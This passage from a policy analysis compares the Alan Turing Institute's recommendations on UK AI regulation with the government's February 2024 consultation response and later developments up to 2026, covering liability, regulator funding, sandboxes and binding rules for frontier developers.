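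The Institute also had an interest in recommending standards, since the Hub depended on government money. DSIT commissioned an evaluation from Taylor and colleagues, who judged the Hub's pilot "widely successful". But DSIT had run the survey and participant interviews itself, and only 29 of the 869 account holders answered the survey. Respondents were mostly positive about the Hub. Most interviewees said they had no way to tell whether it had led anyone to adopt a standard.

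## The government response compared with the Institute's requests

The government gave the Institute part of what it asked for. In February 2024 ministers announced £10 million for regulators and a team inside DSIT to look for AI risks across the economy. They put off the legal duty, dropped the idea of a pooled team of experts and were still studying who should be liable when AI causes harm.

The table gives the source of each request, since only the one on liability certainly appeared in the consultation response.

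| Request | Where the Institute made it | Government decision, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify liability and coordinate on it with other countries | Consultation response | Still under study |
| Give priority to a statutory footing for the principles | White paper recommendation, repeated to the Lords | No duty for now; under review |
| Set out a clear plan for central coordination | White paper recommendation, repeated to the Lords | A team in DSIT and a steering committee |
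| Build shared expertise | White paper recommendation, repeated to the Lords; the Lords evidence suggests a pooled team | A fund instead of a pooled team |
| Make the central function independent and able to resolve conflicts | Lords evidence | Neither |
| Consider new funding for regulators | Lords evidence | £10 million |
| Run sandboxes for large language models with several regulators | Lords evidence | A pilot advisory service from four regulators |
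| Develop standards for large language models and consider compulsory audits | Lords evidence | Continued support for voluntary standards; no compulsory audits |
| Use regulation to encourage attention to the environment | Lords evidence | No change to the principles |

### The statutory duty

Most respondents to the question agreed that a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles would clarify and strengthen their mandates. The UK Government welcomed this support but decided against a duty for now. It argued that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while the framework was still new. Some respondents had warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation.

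It is unclear how committed ministers still were to the duty. In one paragraph they anticipated introducing it after a trial period, and in the next they promised to evaluate whether it was necessary. They had kept that option open in the white paper too, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal. The duty still had no date, which the Institute had complained about.

Ministers said their decision would depend partly on regulators' plans for AI and partly on a review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits. The review could have mattered more than the duty, because the duty alone would not let any regulator demand a document from a company. Around a third of respondents wanted further legal measures, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators.

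### A central function inside government

DSIT had already recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor risks across sectors. The team would keep a register of AI risks and look for any that fell between regulators. This is close to Ostmann's request that each risk have a clear owner, although identifying a risk without an owner does not by itself assign one.

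The arrangement does not meet the Institute's standard of independence. The team is part of the department that wrote the policy, and its job includes evaluating how well the government's own measures work, which creates the conflict of interest the Institute had warned about. The government did promise to consult selected outsiders on its plan for assessing the framework.

The central function also got no power to resolve conflicts. The government planned to set up a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring 2024 to exchange knowledge and coordinate. It also published guidance on applying the principles. Thomas and Krook found this guidance high-level, with questions for regulators to consider and little firm direction. The government's next steps did not include the law Ostmann had suggested to help regulators share information.

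The government had some reason to be cautious. Regulators had told officials at roundtables that the central function should not infringe their independence or statutory remits. The regulators the Institute wanted a committee to help would have resisted one that could overrule them.

### £10 million and no pooled team

The Institute had asked the government only to consider new funding, so almost any sum would have met the request. The government said regulators could use the £10 million for research and for practical tools to deal with AI in their fields, and intended it particularly for regulators with less experience of AI.

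Ministers asked 14 regulators to publish plans for AI. An equal split of the £10 million fund would have given each of them about £714,000, or about £105,000 if the government had included all of the UK's roughly 95 regulators. The smaller sum is perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year. The political news site PoliticsHome reported that the wider £100 million package, which included the £10 million, came from existing funding. The government called the regulators' programme new, and both descriptions could be accurate if DSIT moved existing money into a new programme.

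The decision on the pooled team is more surprising, because the government had proposed the team and a majority of respondents thought it was the most effective way to fill gaps in expertise. Ministers sided with regulators, who had said they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields and support that respected their independence. The government therefore promised to design a different way to support them, with regulators working together where appropriate.

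These objections are reasonable against a team of experts run by central government, but weaker against the voluntary hub outside government that the Institute proposed in 2022. A fund suits regulators that already know what they need, but a small regulator that has barely thought about AI may find it harder to write a good bid than to phone an expert.

The government offered some help with staffing and expertise. It was exploring more flexible pay for specialists, and UK Research and Innovation promised to improve links between regulators and the research it funds. The government named the Alan Turing Institute as one source of expertise that regulators should be able to use.

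### Standards and sandboxes

The Institute and the government already agreed on standards. Many respondents praised the AI Standards Hub, and the government welcomed this. It did not name them, but the list of respondents includes the National Physical Laboratory, one of the Hub's partners. Ministers promised more guidance on checking AI systems and, by the end of 2024, a scheme called AI Management Essentials, which would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI. DSIT was still consulting on the scheme in November 2024.

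None of this was compulsory. The Institute had suggested that the government could make companies audit their models, but ministers said only that they were exploring possible obligations for developers of the most capable models.

The Institute wanted a sandbox involving several regulators, as did most respondents who favoured one. Instead of a sandbox, the government funded the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot run by the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. A company with a new product could ask all four how their rules applied to it, and the Hub would publish anonymised case studies for others.

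The Hub offers advice rather than a supervised trial. The UK Government acknowledged the difference when it explained why the pilot would not give participants access to data or accreditation for their products. Respondents most often named health care and medical devices as the field that would benefit from a sandbox, but the medicines regulator was not one of the Hub's four regulators. A company with a chatbot for patients could therefore get advice from the Hub on data protection and competition law but would have to ask elsewhere about medical safety.

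### Liability and "Count Your Pennies Ltd"

The UK Government illustrated the problem of liability with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a tool that shortlists job candidates. Another fictional British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, developed the tool using a foundation model from a company outside the UK. That model was trained on biased records of past employment. The tool rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She gets no satisfactory explanation and files a discrimination claim, and the investigation finds that the tool discriminates.

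The law commonly places liability on the last company in the chain, which here is the accountancy firm. Quantum would be liable only in limited circumstances, for example if it acted as the firm's agent under equality law, or if it breached a duty of care and caused foreseeable damage. The developer of the foundation model is even harder to hold liable, because some UK laws do not apply to companies abroad. The most likely defendant is therefore the accountancy firm, which did not train the model and may have been unable to check the data.

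The government saw a risk that the companies best placed to remove the bias would have little reason to do so, and that other businesses would avoid AI for fear of being sued over somebody else's mistake. Less than a year earlier, it had used a very similar recruitment tool as an example of how well existing regulators could handle AI. That example focused on the company supplying the tool, but the gap appears when the supply chain also includes a foreign model developer and a customer.

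Most respondents did not think existing law would allocate responsibility fairly, and just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability, but they disagreed about who should be liable. Ministers accepted that there was "no easy answer" and continued their analysis. They agreed with the Institute about the problem but did not provide the clarification it had asked for. They also described a great deal of international work on AI but made no specific commitment on liability across borders.

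### Conditions for binding rules

The government went further on the developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as today's most advanced models. It conceded that regulating AI by its use might miss significant risks from these systems and leave their developers unaccountable. The Institute had made much the same argument to the Lords in September 2023.

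Ministers expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for such developers. Before legislating, the government said it would need to conclude that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and targeted measures could reduce the risks;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
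- new rules would significantly reduce the risks without unduly harming innovation and competition.

The rules might cover risk management, corporate governance and openness about training data. The government suggested choosing which developers they applied to based on how much computing power a company had used to train a model and on tests of what the model could do. Half of those who answered the relevant question thought computing power was an inadequate measure.

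The conditions for legislating are hard to meet, particularly the one about voluntary measures. A government that waits until it has lost confidence in companies' promises will probably legislate after something has gone wrong. Even then, the rules would apply to only a few developers and would do little about a discriminatory recruitment tool built on its maker's own small model.

### Reactions in February 2024

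The Institute's first public comment came from Cosmina Dorobantu, who co-directed its public policy programme. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to UK government response to AI regulation white paper consultation*, a collection of quotations for journalists, Dorobantu welcomed the government's use of regulators' existing expertise but did not mention the requests that the government had turned down or postponed.

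Thomas and Krook saw the response as adding detail to the white paper "rather than a step-change on any key issues". They welcomed the £10 million as an acknowledgement of a gap in support, but said regulators would need more. They also noted that the government had set no timetable for regulators it had not asked for plans, which might lead those regulators to put off dealing with AI. They wanted the non-statutory approach balanced with precautions against present risks, but did not repeat the Institute's call to give the statutory footing priority.

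Michael Birtwistle, commenting for the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), credited ministers with strengthening their approach but called it "all eyes, no hands". In his view, the government could now watch for risks but lacked the powers and resources to prevent them. He compared the £10 million with the hundreds of millions of pounds a year Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. He also objected that the government had proposed nothing for areas without a dedicated regulator, such as the workplace and the administration of tax and benefits.

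Birtwistle wanted binding legislation as soon as possible. He warned against waiting for a scandal like the one at the Post Office, where prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of innocent people. The two institutes agreed on quite a lot, including that the funding was insufficient, but disagreed about how urgently a law was needed.

The Institute's welcome is weak evidence that its ties to government had made it less critical, because the president of the Royal Statistical Society, which had criticised the white paper's lack of ambition, also welcomed the response. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey was less impressed. He told the Science Media Centre that within four weeks of being founded, the French AI company Mistral had raised about as much as the government's whole £100 million package. He expected no legal obligations on AI providers before the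 next election and thought they might take a couple of years.

### Did the Institute influence the decisions?

Where a government decision matches one of the Institute's requests, the request may not have caused it. The UK Government summarised the 409 written responses together and usually reported opinions in broad proportions, without naming who held them. For example, it used "many" to mean a lot of respondents but no more than half. Readers therefore cannot trace any decision in the government's response to the Institute's submission.

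Others had asked for most of the same things. techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted more money for regulators, and regulators asked for it themselves. The DRCF stressed coordination and technical knowledge in its response. The government had also made some decisions before it replied. Birtwistle told the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that officials were already setting up the central risk function.

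The Institute's influence is better judged by the requests that few others made. The Institute wanted a central function with enough power to settle conflicts between regulators, and it suggested holding the producers of large base models legally responsible for their outputs. The government adopted neither proposal. The Institute's clearest successes were on requests that many others also made, so they are weak evidence of its own influence.

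The Institute's earlier research may have already shaped the proposals, leaving less for its consultation response to change. This comparison cannot detect such influence. It is plausible for regulator capacity, where the government had cited the Institute's work. But ministers then rejected the pooled team, the proposal closest to the Institute's idea of shared expertise.

### What had happened by December 2026

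Ministers asked the 14 regulators to explain by 30 April 2024 what risks they saw, what they were doing about them and whether they had the right skills. Regulators published their plans that year, and some described serious staff shortages. The plans gave the government better evidence for the Institute's complaint that regulators lacked capacity than the Institute had been able to offer.

It is less clear what the £10 million bought, or whether the steering committee made much difference. It has also become less certain where in government the central function sits. The government published the AI minister's October 2026 speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Responsibility for AI policy seems to have moved away from DSIT as it existed in 2024.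 Members of techUK had wanted an independent body partly to avoid this kind of disruption.

Labour won the July 2024 general election, and in that month's King's Speech the new government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Sir Patrick Vallance, whose review had recommended a multi-regulator sandbox, became a minister in DSIT. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that he answered for the government when the Lords debated their committee's report on large language models that November.

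Regulators still have no duty to have due regard to the principles. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker called for a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt them (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the UK still relied on existing regulators and laws in September. Rogoyski's estimate of a couple of years was therefore optimistic. A government spokesperson told the magazine that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient".

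Ministers have acted faster on developers of advanced models, though without much agreement. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Later in October, the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) explained in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

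Such powers could apply to the foreign developer in the Count Your Pennies case, whom existing regulators would struggle to reach. They would not necessarily help Ms Smith, because a power to inspect a company does not make the company liable to a rejected candidate. The clause also has little to do with the duty the Institute wanted to place on regulators.

A dedicated AI law looks further away. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing such a law. The Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, had told the Lords in 2023 that acting at home would put Britain in a better position to promote its policies abroad.
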